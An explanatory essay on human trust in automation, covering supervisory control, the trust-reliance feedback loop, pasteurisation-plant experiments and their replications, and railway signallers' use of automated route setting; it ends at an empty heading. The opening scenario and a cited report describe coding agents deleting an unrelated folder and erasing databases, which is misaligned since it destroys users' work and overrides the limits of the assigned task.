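# Loss of human trust in automation: monitoring, intervention and the effect on human-machine teams

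## Trust in automation and what happens when it is lost

Trust in automation is a person's attitude that a machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, have examined it in settings ranging from process plants and aircraft cockpits to work with AI agents that write software. Much of their interest comes from the fact that people who see their automation fail may start to watch it closely, override it or switch it off, and the human-machine team can then lose the benefit of having it.

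### An afternoon with a coding agent

Suppose a developer has one afternoon to move a web service to a new database and write a design document that her colleagues need by evening. She gives the database job to an AI coding agent, a program that plans its own approach, runs commands and edits files, and starts on the document. This goes well for an hour, until she notices that the agent has deleted a settings folder unrelated to the job. Restoring the folder takes ten minutes, but from then on she keeps the agent's window open beside the document and reads each command as it runs. Twice she halts the agent over a command that turns out to be harmless. At four o'clock she shuts it down and finishes the database job herself. She does it well, but the document is only half written when her colleagues ask for it.

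She lost ten minutes to the failure and most of the afternoon to her response, but the response may still have been reasonable. She couldn't tell from what she saw that afternoon whether the agent was likely to delete something else, perhaps something with no backup. If it was, finishing the document late was justified. If the deletion was a one-off, she gave up help she could have used.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives two examples of irreversible mistakes by coding agents: deleted files and the erasure of databases by an agent from the software company Replit.

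### Supervisory control

Engineers call the developer's role supervisory control, meaning that a person oversees a machine that does the task. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain the term in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report from the US National Research Council. They take it from the supervisor of a human staff, who gives general directions, lets the staff turn them into detailed actions, and receives a summary of the results. A very simple example is an elevator operator who reverses the closing doors for a late passenger. In their more serious example, a nuclear power plant, electronics trigger the emergency safeguards in an extreme abnormality, while the human supervisor takes the follow-up actions and manages lesser faults.

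Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. Monitoring means checking what the automation is doing or has produced, which takes attention or time. Intervention means stopping, correcting or overriding the automation, or taking the task back. Sheridan's *Automation*, a short essay on the field, adds diagnosing the problem as a step between monitoring and intervention. The developer skipped this step when she halted two harmless commands.

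The scheme has carried over to AI agents with some changes. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and asked them to diagram how they supervised the agents. The researchers identified seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets, in which the developer turns repeated guidance into something reusable. Fixing the code by hand is a separate stage from teaching the agent to do better.

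Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers monitor agents both while they work and after they finish. But as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, the code that a developer reviews afterward may not show that the agent ran a command or read a secret. A developer who worries that an agent will delete folders therefore has a reason to watch the commands themselves.

One supervisor cannot follow every event in an automated system, because the system is too complex and acts partly on its own. For this reason, Sheridan and Hennessy treat trust as a central part of supervisory control.

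### Trust, trustworthiness, reliability and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. An agent can be a person or a machine that acts on someone's behalf. The conditions of uncertainty and vulnerability matter because a person who has nothing at stake has no occasion to trust or distrust the machine. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still opens its chapter on trust with this definition.

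Defining trust as an attitude separates it from reliance, which is the act of leaving the task to the automation without checking or taking over. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The developer comes to believe that the agent deletes things it shouldn't (belief), grows uneasy (attitude), decides to keep an eye on it (intention) and reads its commands (behaviour).

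Trust alone does not determine whether people rely on automation. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Reliance also depends a good deal on self-confidence, a person's belief in their own ability to do the task by hand. People with low trust and high self-confidence tend to prefer manual control. Someone who had never moved a database might have had the same misgivings about the agent but kept it running because they had no alternative.

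Some definitions of trust include an intention to rely on the system. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) cites one that defines trust as how far a user is "confident in and willing to rely on" a system in the presence of risks. Lee and See object to such definitions because they hide the other causes of behaviour. Under them, a pilot who takes the controls out of boredom would count as distrustful.

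Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Reliability is narrower, and means the share of occasions on which the automation does its task correctly. Two agents that each get 99 jobs in 100 right are equally reliable, but if one fails by misspelling a comment and the other by wiping a database, the first is much more trustworthy. Lee and See sort the information that trust can rest on into performance (what the automation does, including its reliability), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). The operator sees only some of this information. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the operator's actions depend on perceived rather than actual trustworthiness.

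### The feedback loop

Lee and See's main theoretical proposal is that trust and reliance form a closed loop:

1. The person observes how the automation performs.
2. Trust rises or falls in the light of what the person saw.
3. Trust, together with self-confidence, workload and perceived risk, changes how far the person relies on the automation.
4. Reliance determines what the person is in a position to observe next.

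The fourth step causes most of the trouble. A person who does not trust a system tends not to use it, so they learn little about what it can do and have little basis for trusting it more. The severity of this problem depends on the type of automation. If a system highlights possible targets on a screen, an operator can ignore its advice and still check it against the raw picture. An operator can see what a pump controller can do only while it is running the pump. The coding agent is closer to the pump controller. While the developer read its commands, she was still collecting evidence about it, including two alarms she raised that proved false, but she could collect no more after she shut it down.

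High trust can also reinforce itself. People may check a highly trusted system less often, miss some of its faults, and trust it more as a result. Lee and See add that a small initial difference in two people's willingness to try automation can lead to a lasting difference in their trust. The slightly more willing person uses it, sees it work and trusts it more, while the other takes manual control and never sees it work.

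A trust violation is an event that lowers trust. It is usually a failure, but an unexpected action can be enough. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes test flights of a small two-seat aeroplane that could fly itself with a safety pilot on board. If the nose dipped suddenly just after lift-off, the pilot's stress rose and trust fell, even when the movement was safe.

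### The trust threshold

A person's trust in automation can fall slightly without changing what they do. The trust threshold is the level below which they no longer leave the automation to work unchecked. Sheridan and Hennessy described this idea in 1984 without using the term. They wrote that an operator who lacks trust may spend much additional time checking the system's low-level functions, and "beyond some point" will prefer to do the task in person and will do it more efficiently that way. Their account implies that a loss of trust leads first to checking and, if it deepens, to taking over.

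The threshold changes with the situation. On the test flights that Wang and colleagues studied, it was very low while the aircraft taxied, rose through the take-off roll and peaked at landing. The pilot's hand hovered over the autopilot disengage switch during take-off and moved away in cruise. People can therefore become more guarded when a mistake would do more harm, even if the machine has done nothing wrong. Two pilots and three engineers drew the threshold curves afterwards from video and flight data, so the curves illustrate the concept rather than measure it. While taxiing, pilots sometimes took over because the system drove too gently for their taste. Wang and colleagues have to represent this impatience as a rise in the threshold, but it might be simpler to say that not every intervention is about trust.

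### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Whether a loss of trust is a bad thing depends on how much trust the system deserved. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's actual trustworthiness. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. (The National Academies report argues for studying distrust separately, as something related to trust and not merely the bottom of the same scale.)

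Parasuraman and Riley introduced corresponding terms for behaviour in 1997, when they distinguished the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is relying on automation more than its performance warrants. Lee and See's examples are an Airbus A320 whose pilots failed to intervene as the autopilot flew it into a crash, and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours while its crew relied on a faulty navigation system, then ran aground. Disuse is relying on automation less than its performance warrants, as paper mill operators did when they rejected automatic controllers. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people around it.

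Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. When faults are rare, even an alarm that works as specified can give operators good reason to stop listening to it. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in one of every hundred fault-free hours. Over a thousand hours, the operator will hear about eleven alarms, ten of them false.

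Good calibration also involves what Lee and See call specificity, meaning that trust can attach to one function of a system or to its capability at a given moment. The developer, for example, might have kept using the agent to write tests but barred it from deleting files. Raees and Papangelis go further and ask for appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice case by case and act on the difference. A person who knows that a system is right nine times in ten has calibrated trust but may still be unable to tell which answers are wrong.

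Calibration has a second limit. The National Academies report, drawing on work by Erin Chiou and John Lee, notes that people may do well to rely on an AI system that performs a task worse than they would, if this frees them for something more important. In the case of the lost afternoon, taking the job back could have been disuse even if the developer was better than the agent at moving databases.

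### Watching, overriding and giving up

People who lose trust in a machine may monitor it more, intervene more or abandon it, and each response affects the team differently. Monitoring lets the machine keep working but takes up the person's attention. Intervention changes what the machine does, and may undo a correct action as easily as a wrong one. Abandonment frees the person from monitoring, but they must do the whole task by hand and no longer see evidence that might have restored their trust.

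People do not always pass through these stages in order. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reports a pilot's remark that a single mistake by an automatic ground-collision avoidance system would probably lead pilots to turn it off. This is one pilot's guess about other pilots, but it describes them going straight to abandoning the system.

Studies that measure only one response to lost trust can miss the other. A researcher who counts only how often people switch a system off will miss a developer who leaves an agent running but reads every command. A researcher who measures only checking time can't distinguish a person who has abandoned the machine from one who trusts it completely, because neither spends any time checking.

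### Three views of what to do

Some argue that trust decides whether people use automation at all, so designers must plan for it from the start. Others argue that reliability and understanding matter more, and that designers should work on those. A third view is that close monitoring is often the right response to a failure.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Does the loss of trust itself make people monitor and intervene, or do they react to the risk the failure revealed? How much does checking burden the team, and when does it catch enough errors to be worthwhile? How far does trust fall after a failure, and how does it return? It is also unclear how well machines can manage any of this through trust repair or variable autonomy. Trust repair is anything a system or its makers do after a violation to restore trust, such as offering an apology or an explanation. Variable autonomy is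 an arrangement that raises or lowers the machine's freedom to act during the work.

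## The view that trust decides whether automation is used

People who want trust to be among the first concerns of design start from the fact that an operator who can switch a machine off also decides how much work it does. However capable the machine is, the team gains from it only while the operator lets it work, and gains little if the operator insists on watching every step. If operators keep an accurate controller switched off, the output is the same as it would be without the controller, but someone has still paid for it.

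Sheridan, in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, takes it as established by research that proper use of automation depends highly on the operator's trust. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003), in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, turned this into advice for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, whose project leaders were planning computer tools for air traffic controllers. They list seven matters that such projects must address, with trust first, before workload, skills and recovery from system failure. Controllers have always had to trust their radar and radios, but Kelly and colleagues expected trust in the new tools to be harder to gain and easier to lose. They aimed for trust to be well calibrated rather than as high as possible.

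Supporters of the view can argue that operators act on how trustworthy a machine seems, which they may have to judge from a display, a few hours of behaviour and perhaps one odd movement. A sceptic might object that trust needs no separate planning because it will follow if engineers build a reliable machine, and this argument is a possible reply. Lee and See add that trust matters less in stable settings with fixed procedures than where direct observation is impractical.

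### Muir's theory

Much of the evidence for this view goes back to Bonnie Muir of the University of Toronto, whose papers of 1987 and 1994 built a theory of trust in machines from two theories of trust between people. According to Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Muir adopted the sociologist Bernard Barber's idea that trust is a set of expectations: that the natural and social order will persist, that others are technically competent, and that they will honour a duty to put someone else's interests before their own. She also drew on John Rempel and colleagues, who studied close relationships and proposed that, as two people get to know each other, their trust rests first on predictability, later on dependability and finally on faith.

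For a machine such as a pump, these terms mean roughly the following:

- **Predictability** is how consistently the pump behaves from one moment to the next.
- **Dependability** is how far the operator can count on the pump as a whole to do its job.
- **Faith** is the expectation that the pump will cope with situations the operator has not yet seen.

Muir expected trust in a machine to develop in the same order as trust in a partner. The order matters to designers because it affects what new users need first. If people first base their trust on predictability, the machine should be visibly consistent from the first hour. If they begin with faith, the machine's reputation and first impression will matter more, since new users will form a view before they have much evidence.

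### The milk plant

Muir and Neville Moray tested the theory in a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises milk. *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments that used the simulation. Jieun Lee later rebuilt the simulation and described how it works.

Raw milk collects in a main vat, and a pump sends it through a heater. If the milk leaves the heater between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius, a valve directs it to the output vat. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the main vat to be heated again. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run dry. The operator must set the heater's steam by hand, but can either type in the pump's flow rate or switch to an automatic controller that matches the flow to the incoming milk.

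The operators in the experiment that Jieun Lee repeated were six male engineering students. They had to complete at least seven training sessions before working with a pump that could have two kinds of fault. A control fault made the pump deliver a different flow from the one requested, and a display fault made the screen show a different flow from the real one. Each fault could be absent, constant or random, which made nine versions of the plant. In the rebuilt simulation, a constant fault meant a flow or a reading 10% too high. The operators filled in a questionnaire about how far they trusted the pump and how they judged its competence, predictability, dependability and other qualities.

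### What Muir and Moray found

Operators used automation more when they trusted it, with a high positive correlation, and preferred to do the work by hand when they distrusted it. The less they trusted it, the more closely they monitored it. For supporters of the view, low trust therefore harms a team in two ways, because operators do more work by hand and devote more attention to the machine. Both results are correlations, though, and a visible fault could lower trust and attract attention without either causing the other.

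*The dynamics of trust* gives some further support for the link between trust and use. Its two simulated process-control experiments compared trust in automation with trust in a human partner in equivalent situations. Trust was correlated with how people divided the tasks in both cases, but more strongly when the partner was a machine.

Any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust significantly, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. For instance, a screen that reads 10% high may not spoil any milk. The operators' reaction makes sense because a harmless error is still evidence about how well the machine was built and what else may go wrong with it. A fault that an engineer ranks low because it does little damage may therefore still reduce the operator's trust.

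Trust also depended on the form of the error. According to Jieun Lee's account of the original results, operators trusted the exact pump most, the pump with a constant error less, and the pump with a random error least. Trust grew with practice when the error was constant, even though such a pump has a reliability of zero by a strict count of correct responses. It did not grow when the error was random. An operator can learn to compensate for a constant error, but not for a random one. For example, to get 20 litres a second from a pump that always delivers 10% too much, the operator can ask for about 18.2.

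Operators who distrusted one function of an automatic component also trusted another function of the same component less, but their trust in an independent component, or in other systems, did not fall. Designers might therefore limit the loss of trust after a failure by splitting a system into visibly independent parts. If the finding carries over to software, the developer whose coding agent deleted a folder would also have grown warier of the tests that the same agent wrote, but not of a separate spelling checker. This extrapolation is uncertain because the finding comes from a pump, which is very different from a coding agent. An AI agent that does many jobs with one underlying model has no obvious internal boundary at which distrust would stop.

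Team members may also affect each other's trust in automation, which Renata and Lee model in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*. They question the usual assumption that trust within a team converges, which rests on studies lasting hours or days. They suggest that on missions as long as deep space exploration, small disturbances might lead to quite different levels of trust in the end. If so, an early failure seen by one crew member could affect trust more than its size would suggest.

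### Trust and self-confidence

Operators' reliance on automation depends on their self-confidence as well as their trust, so a prediction of what they will do has to combine the two. In *Trust and Human Intervention in Automated Systems*, Moray, Hiskes and colleagues observed that many writers claimed that humans and computers do better together than apart, but that hardly anyone had built a quantitative model of what makes humans intervene. John Lee, whose doctoral work Moray supervised, supplied a model. In a 1992 study of how trust changes over time, Lee and Moray suggested that operators choose between manual and automatic control by comparing their trust in the controller with their self-confidence. They developed the idea in a 1994 paper. The experiments used a pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers and appear in Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators'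 adaptation to automation*.

The basic rule is simple. Operators whose trust exceeds their self-confidence tend to use the automatic controller, and operators whose self-confidence exceeds their trust tend to work by hand. But people don't switch the moment the balance tips. They tend to carry on as they were, and some lean towards automation or manual control whatever the balance. John Lee's model is a time series that allows for this. In simplified form it looks like this:

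*use now = a × (use last time) + b × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias + random variation*

Here "use" is the percentage of time the operator leaves the controller on automatic. The number *a* is the strength of habit, and *b* is how strongly the operator responds to the gap between trust and self-confidence.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that people rate trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100, *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the personal bias is 25, and there is no random variation. An experienced operator has a trust of 80 and a self-confidence of 60. Her use of the automation settles at 70%, because half her previous use (35), half the gap between trust and self-confidence (10) and the bias (25) add up to 70. A failure then lowers her trust to 40, 20 below her self-confidence. Her use drops to 50% in the next period, then to 40% and 35%, and eventually levels off at 30%.

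A novice sees the same failure, and his trust also falls from 80 to 40. But his self-confidence is only 30, so his trust is still higher. His use of the controller starts at 100% and levels off at 60%. He trusts the controller no more than the experienced operator does, but he leaves it on for twice as much of the time.

A designer who measured only trust would expect these two people to behave alike. The model also implies that training in manual control, which raises self-confidence, could make people use automation less even if they trusted it as much as before. A novice, meanwhile, may keep relying on a machine he distrusts because he thinks he would do worse himself. If he is wrong about that, increasing his trust would only make him rely on the machine more.

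In John Lee's second experiment, the model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. This does not mean that trust explained that much, because the model also included operators' previous choices and personal biases, which are enough to predict the behaviour of anyone who seldom changes their mind. In a third experiment, the model still described operators' choices under different faults, and the personal biases matched their general attitudes to automation. In the fourth, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, as Muir and Moray's operators had.

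### Repeating the milk plant experiment

Jieun Lee ran the experiment with the rebuilt plant twice at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. The full replication followed the original procedure with male students. The partial replication used engineering undergraduates, half of them women, and gave them one run with each version of the plant instead of four. She excluded five people across the two studies because they failed to keep enough milk in the main vat and their plants crashed.

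| | Muir and Moray | Full replication | Partial replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 12, of whom 9 analysed | 12, of whom 10 analysed |
| Time with the pump on automatic | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Mean score (share of milk pasteurised) | 97% | 94% | 87% |
| Correlation between trust and automatic use | high, positive | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Best predictor of overall trust, early to late | faith, dependability, predictability | dependability throughout | dependability, except for faith at the end of training |

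The original finding about the order in which trust develops did not replicate. Muir had predicted that people would start with predictability and end with faith, but the original experiment showed the reverse. In the full replication, dependability was the best predictor of trust from the first use of the automatic pump to the end, and in the partial replication it was the best predictor at every point but one. Dependability again came first in further experiments that the same group published in 2022.

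Jieun Lee also did not reproduce Muir and Moray's finding that trust rested mainly on the pump's competence, which the questionnaire tied to producing the requested flow. Her participants based their trust mostly on what she calls responsibility, meaning that the pump did its job and kept the vat at the right level.

The evidence for both the original order and the new one is weak. The original experiment had six participants, and the analysis of each stage in the full replication used data from nine. The questionnaire may also favour dependability. Participants rated how far they could count on the pump to do its job and, separately, how far they trusted it, and these two questions are nearly the same.

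In an online atlas of replications, FORRT lists one replication of *Trust in automation. Part II* and marks it as failed. The label fits the finding about the order in which trust develops, but a reader could easily take it to cover everything in the original paper. The argument that designers should put trust first depends much more on whether people who trust automation more also use it more and monitor it less.

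The replications give only modest support to the view that trust decides whether automation is used. A correlation of 0.31 means that trust accounts for about a tenth of the variation in automatic use, and a correlation of 0.09 is indistinguishable from no link. Of the nine people in the analysis of the full replication, three never used the automatic pump and three used nothing else, so no change in trust over 36 runs altered who controlled the pump for these six. Parasuraman and Riley had warned in 1997 that large individual differences make the use of automation hard to predict.

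The partial replication has a more direct example of trust without use. After each run, participants said whether they trusted the pump, and they said yes 75 times out of 90. Yet on average they ran the pump on automatic only about a quarter of the time. Jieun Lee asked 11 people about the automatic controller after they first tried it, and 10 said they would like to use it, but 6 of the 11 then ran the pump by hand in the main experiment.

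Comparing trust with self-confidence improves the prediction only a little. When participants in the partial replication rated their trust above their self-confidence, they used automatic control 31% of the time, against 25% when self-confidence was higher. This gap is small, and the 90 cases come from just ten people, though Jieun Lee regards the pattern as clear evidence for the rule. Use was lowest, at 18%, in the eight cases where the two ratings were equal, which the rule does not predict. Trust and self-confidence also tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.59, so the difference between them, which the model relies on, was often small.

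Self-confidence may better explain why the full replication differed so much from the original. The replication's participants found manual control hard and told Jieun Lee afterwards that they expected the automatic pump to get them a better score. Lee also notes that automation was far more familiar in 2018 than in the 1980s. The two plants may also have differed in difficulty, because she lacked some of the original settings and chose a normal flow of 20 litres a second, while the picture of the original display shows 80.

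The replications gave more support to the finding that harmless faults lower trust. In both, a random display error lowered trust, though it had no significant effect on the score. But a constant control error, which did hurt scores, produced no significant fall in overall trust. The claim that "any sign of incompetence" lowers trust is therefore too strong, at least for signs that people can miss. In interviews after the full replication, nine of the twelve participants said they had noticed errors, but they could not tell control errors from display errors.

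Neither replication retested the link between trust and monitoring. Jieun Lee recorded scores, manual pump commands and time on automatic, none of which shows how often participants checked the pump. In this line of research, the evidence that people watch distrusted automation more closely still comes from Muir and Moray and from John Lee's fourth experiment. Moray was involved in both studies, which used a simulated pasteurisation plant.

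Trust seems to influence whether people use automation, but not to decide it alone. In Muir and Moray's study, the group that ran the pump by hand 88% of the time had the best scores of the three, perhaps because they had so little else to do. A supporter of the view could therefore object that a plant with one pump is a poor place to look for the harm distrust does.

The argument is stronger when one person is responsible for more machines than they can watch. Webb and Hunt (2026) argue that a team of capable robots adds little if its operator will not leave the robots to work, so designers should treat the operator's trust as a requirement from the start.

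## The view that reliability and understanding matter more than trust

Even if an operator's trust is a requirement, it is an attitude, and engineers can change only the machine, its display and the operator's training. Critics of the trust-first view think designers should focus on improving these directly. Repairing a pump that delivers the wrong flow helps the plant whether or not the operator trusts it. Raising the operator's trust while the pump is still faulty invites misuse.

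Automation must first be reasonably reliable, because a good display can't make up for a machine that is wrong too often. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, cite a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, which found that automation less than 70% reliable was worse than no automation. But safety-critical systems are usually far more reliable than that, and their operators are well trained. Balfe and colleagues therefore expected other factors to matter more there, including whether operators understand what the automation is doing.

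### Railway signallers and their automation

Most of the research on trust had used simulations and novices, so Balfe and colleagues watched experienced people at work. They chose Automated Route Setting (ARS), a system that has run on parts of the British railway for decades. ARS follows the timetable to set a route for each train, and decides which train goes first when some are late. Signallers oversee ARS and can switch it off, but rarely do. More often they stop it from acting on one section of track, or set a route before ARS does. ARS doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers rely on experience to know when to step in.

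The researchers observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. All were men with at least five years' experience of ARS. Each observation ran from 4.30 to 6 in the afternoon, and the observer coded what the signaller was doing every five seconds. "Quiet time" covered anything unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper.

| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
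|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Quiet time | 22% | 4% | 66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4% | 21% |

After the observation, each man rated 19 statements about ARS, including "I understand how ARS works" and "I trust ARS". Traffic at each workstation was nearly the same every afternoon, so the researchers could compare the three signallers observed there. They sorted 19 men into low, medium and high groups for monitoring, intervention and quiet time, then compared the answers of the low and high groups.

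The eight men who intervened least were more likely than the five who intervened most to say that they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions, that they could rely on it, and that they trusted it. They were less likely to call it unpredictable. The two groups' ratings of its competence did not differ significantly. Signallers with a lot of quiet time were more likely to find ARS easy to understand. The answers of those who monitored most and those who monitored least did not differ significantly.

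Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems. But the study could not fairly test the effect of reliability, because all the signallers used the same system. They all agreed that ARS performs well in normal running, and most thought it coped badly with disruption. If operators agree about a system's reliability, it cannot explain why some of them intervene more than others, but it might matter a great deal if half of them used a version that often broke down.

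The study also does not show that understanding matters more than trust. Responses to the statement "I trust ARS" differed between the two intervention groups almost as sharply as responses to the statements about understanding, and Balfe and colleagues treat understanding as one dimension of trust. People who put trust first could reasonably cite the study as evidence for their view.

The statistics are also fragile. Comparing two groups on 19 statements for each of three activities takes 57 tests. Nine were significant, but about three would be expected to be significant by chance. One man, observed twice at the same workstation on days when everything ran smoothly, intervened much more on one day than on the other, so a signaller's group may reflect the day as much as the man. The researchers also asked the men whether they understood ARS but did not test their understanding. Those who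 intervened least were more likely to agree that it "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although it gives no indication of the route it will set. They may have known the system well enough to work out from the screen what it would do, or they may have liked it and rated it highly on everything.

A simpler result gives the critics more support. On average the signallers were neutral about trusting ARS, and most thought it less competent than themselves, yet only one chose to work without it. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers learn when they can leave the system alone, and take over at other times. If so, they were making considerable use of automation they did not particularly trust.

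### Working out who depends on whom

A railway that wanted its signallers to understand ARS better would still need to know what to show them. In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues complain that models of teamwork tend to list desirable traits, such as clear roles and effective communication, which give engineers little practical guidance. Johnson and Bradshaw extended the complaint to trust in a 2021 chapter, *The Role of Interdependence in Trust*. A list of factors that raise trust may include transparency, but a designer can't work out from it which facts to put on the screen, or when. In 2013, both men had also warned, with Robert Hoffman, that findings from students in simulations may not carry over to real work.

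Johnson and colleagues' alternative starts with what the job requires. They use "capacity" for everything needed to do an activity competently alone: knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. A robot sent to fetch a soda has to know where the refrigerator is, be able to open it, and have enough battery for the trip. If it lacks any of these, it is dependent. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that team members use to manage such dependencies. A dependency is hard if the job cannot go ahead unless someone meets it, and soft if meeting it is optional but could improve the work.

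Meeting one dependency often creates another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a system that sets routes saves the signaller work, but the signaller then needs to know which route it is about to set.

How much the partners need to know about each other depends on how closely their work is linked. In *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration*, Verhagen and colleagues distinguish four relationships, from complete independence to required interdependence, in which neither partner can carry out an action without the other's help. They consider these differences critical to trust between people and machines, which suggests that the two lines of research could be combined.

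### A partner that never makes mistakes

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) tested whether reliability is enough to make a machine a good partner, even if it tells people little. Each of 24 students at Delft University of Technology worked with a software agent in a simulated building of nine rooms, collecting coloured blocks and delivering them in a set order. The partners could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room they were in. The researchers programmed the agent to perform perfectly, but it reported only that it had finished a task.

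Every student played at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the student had to direct each step, such as entering a room or picking up a block. At the second level, one command covered several steps. At the third, the student could tell the agent to find or deliver a particular colour. At the highest, a single command started the whole task, and the agent chose which block to fetch.

As the agent's autonomy rose, the students found it less demanding to manage but harder to follow. At the highest level, the student and agent often wasted time holding blocks of the same colour, and the agent got in the student's way at doorways far more than at other levels. Teams lost ten blocks, five of them at the highest level. When the researchers asked which team had performed best, 63% of the students chose the third level and 17% the highest. One student liked the third level because it was "automatic,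 but still have control".

The effect on overall performance is less clear. Average completion time was longer at the highest level than at the third, but the differences between levels were not statistically significant. Johnson and colleagues point out that the highest level was not the fastest for 83% of students, but the expected figure would be 75% if there were no real difference between the four levels. The experiment shows that a perfectly reliable agent can be hard to work with, but it did not test whether better information would have solved the problem, because no version had the agent tell its partner what it was doing.

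### Observability, predictability and directability

*Coactive Design* translates interdependence into three requirements for a machine and the people who work with it. Observability means each partner can see what it needs to know about the other's state and knowledge of the task. Predictability means each partner's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them. Directability means each partner can influence what the other does.

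Suppose a late express and a stopping train are approaching the same junction, and only one can go first. The driver of the stopping train has just phoned to say that a passenger is ill, so the train will have to wait at the next station, blocking the line. The signaller knows this but ARS does not. A designer could go through what the decision requires:

| What the decision requires | Who has it | What to build |
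|---|---|---|
| Train positions and the timetable | Both | Nothing new |
| News of the ill passenger | The signaller | A box for entering an expected delay (directability) |
| An estimate of the delay that each order would cause | ARS | A display of the estimate (observability) |
| The order that ARS is about to choose | ARS | A preview of the route before ARS sets it (predictability) |
| The power to hold a train at the junction | Both | A control that stops ARS here but leaves it running elsewhere (directability) |

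ARS already has the last of these. With the others, the signaller would see that ARS was about to send the stopping train first, enter the expected wait, and watch ARS change the order. Without them, he has to guess what ARS will do, and may set the route himself to be safe, even when ARS would have chosen the right order.

Trust does not appear in the table, and the designer could test the result without measuring it, by counting how many wrong decisions signallers catch and how many correct ones they override. This is the main attraction, but the approach has less evidence behind it than its clarity might suggest. Johnson and colleagues cite as an example their own results in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a US competition in which 26 teams from eight countries operated simulated disaster-response robots, but a competition can't separate the merits of a design method from the skill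 of the engineers who used it.

### Is trust a scientific concept?

Some critics doubt that trust explains behaviour at all. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that human factors researchers tend to adopt folk models, everyday ideas about the mind that sound like explanations. Their main example is complacency, the supposed state of people who stop checking a machine that usually works. They make three criticisms, each of which can also be made of trust.

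One criticism of folk models is that they replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things that researchers can measure. If the only sign that an operator distrusted a controller is that he turned it off, then saying that he did so out of distrust adds nothing.

Dekker and Hollnagel also claim that folk models cannot be falsified. When an operator says he distrusts a machine but goes on using it, a researcher can always attribute this to workload or low self-confidence and keep the theory.

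Finally, they say that such models are easily applied to situations they were never meant for, as might happen when a finding about pumps is used as advice about coding agents. They recommend paying less attention to inferred states of mind and more to performance. A researcher studying the developer and her coding agent might record which commands she read, which she halted and how many of those were harmful, without asking how she felt about the agent.

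Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended three concepts: trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (roughly, a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They pointed to a large body of experiments on all three and rejected the charge that the concepts cannot be falsified. Researchers can model the concepts computationally and measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings. The results are distinct from measures of performance.

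The reply is convincing on falsification. Muir predicted that trust would develop from predictability to faith, and her experiment with Moray contradicted that prediction. John Lee's model can also be tested, because the coefficient linking use of the controller to the gap between trust and self-confidence could turn out to be zero. Defining trust as an attitude also avoids the circularity if researchers measure it separately from behavior.

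Trust can be measurable and still explain little of how operators use automation. In the two replications of the milk plant experiment, trust accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the use of the automatic pump. This gives some support to Dekker and Hollnagel's advice to look at performance, because a designer who can directly observe what operators check and override may learn little more from a trust rating.

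The dispute continues. *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025), a defence of the discipline, says that the 2008 reply "thoroughly debunked" the 2004 critique, and accuses Joost de Winter and Yke Bauke Eisma of using evidence selectively when they revived it in 2024. This exchange was about situation awareness, including whether measures of it correlate with performance. De Winter and Eisma (2025) replied in *Ergonomics and human factors* that the field was "still fading". For trust, at least, "debunked" seems too strong, because showing that researchers can measure an attitude does not establish how much it explains.

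### Acting before understanding

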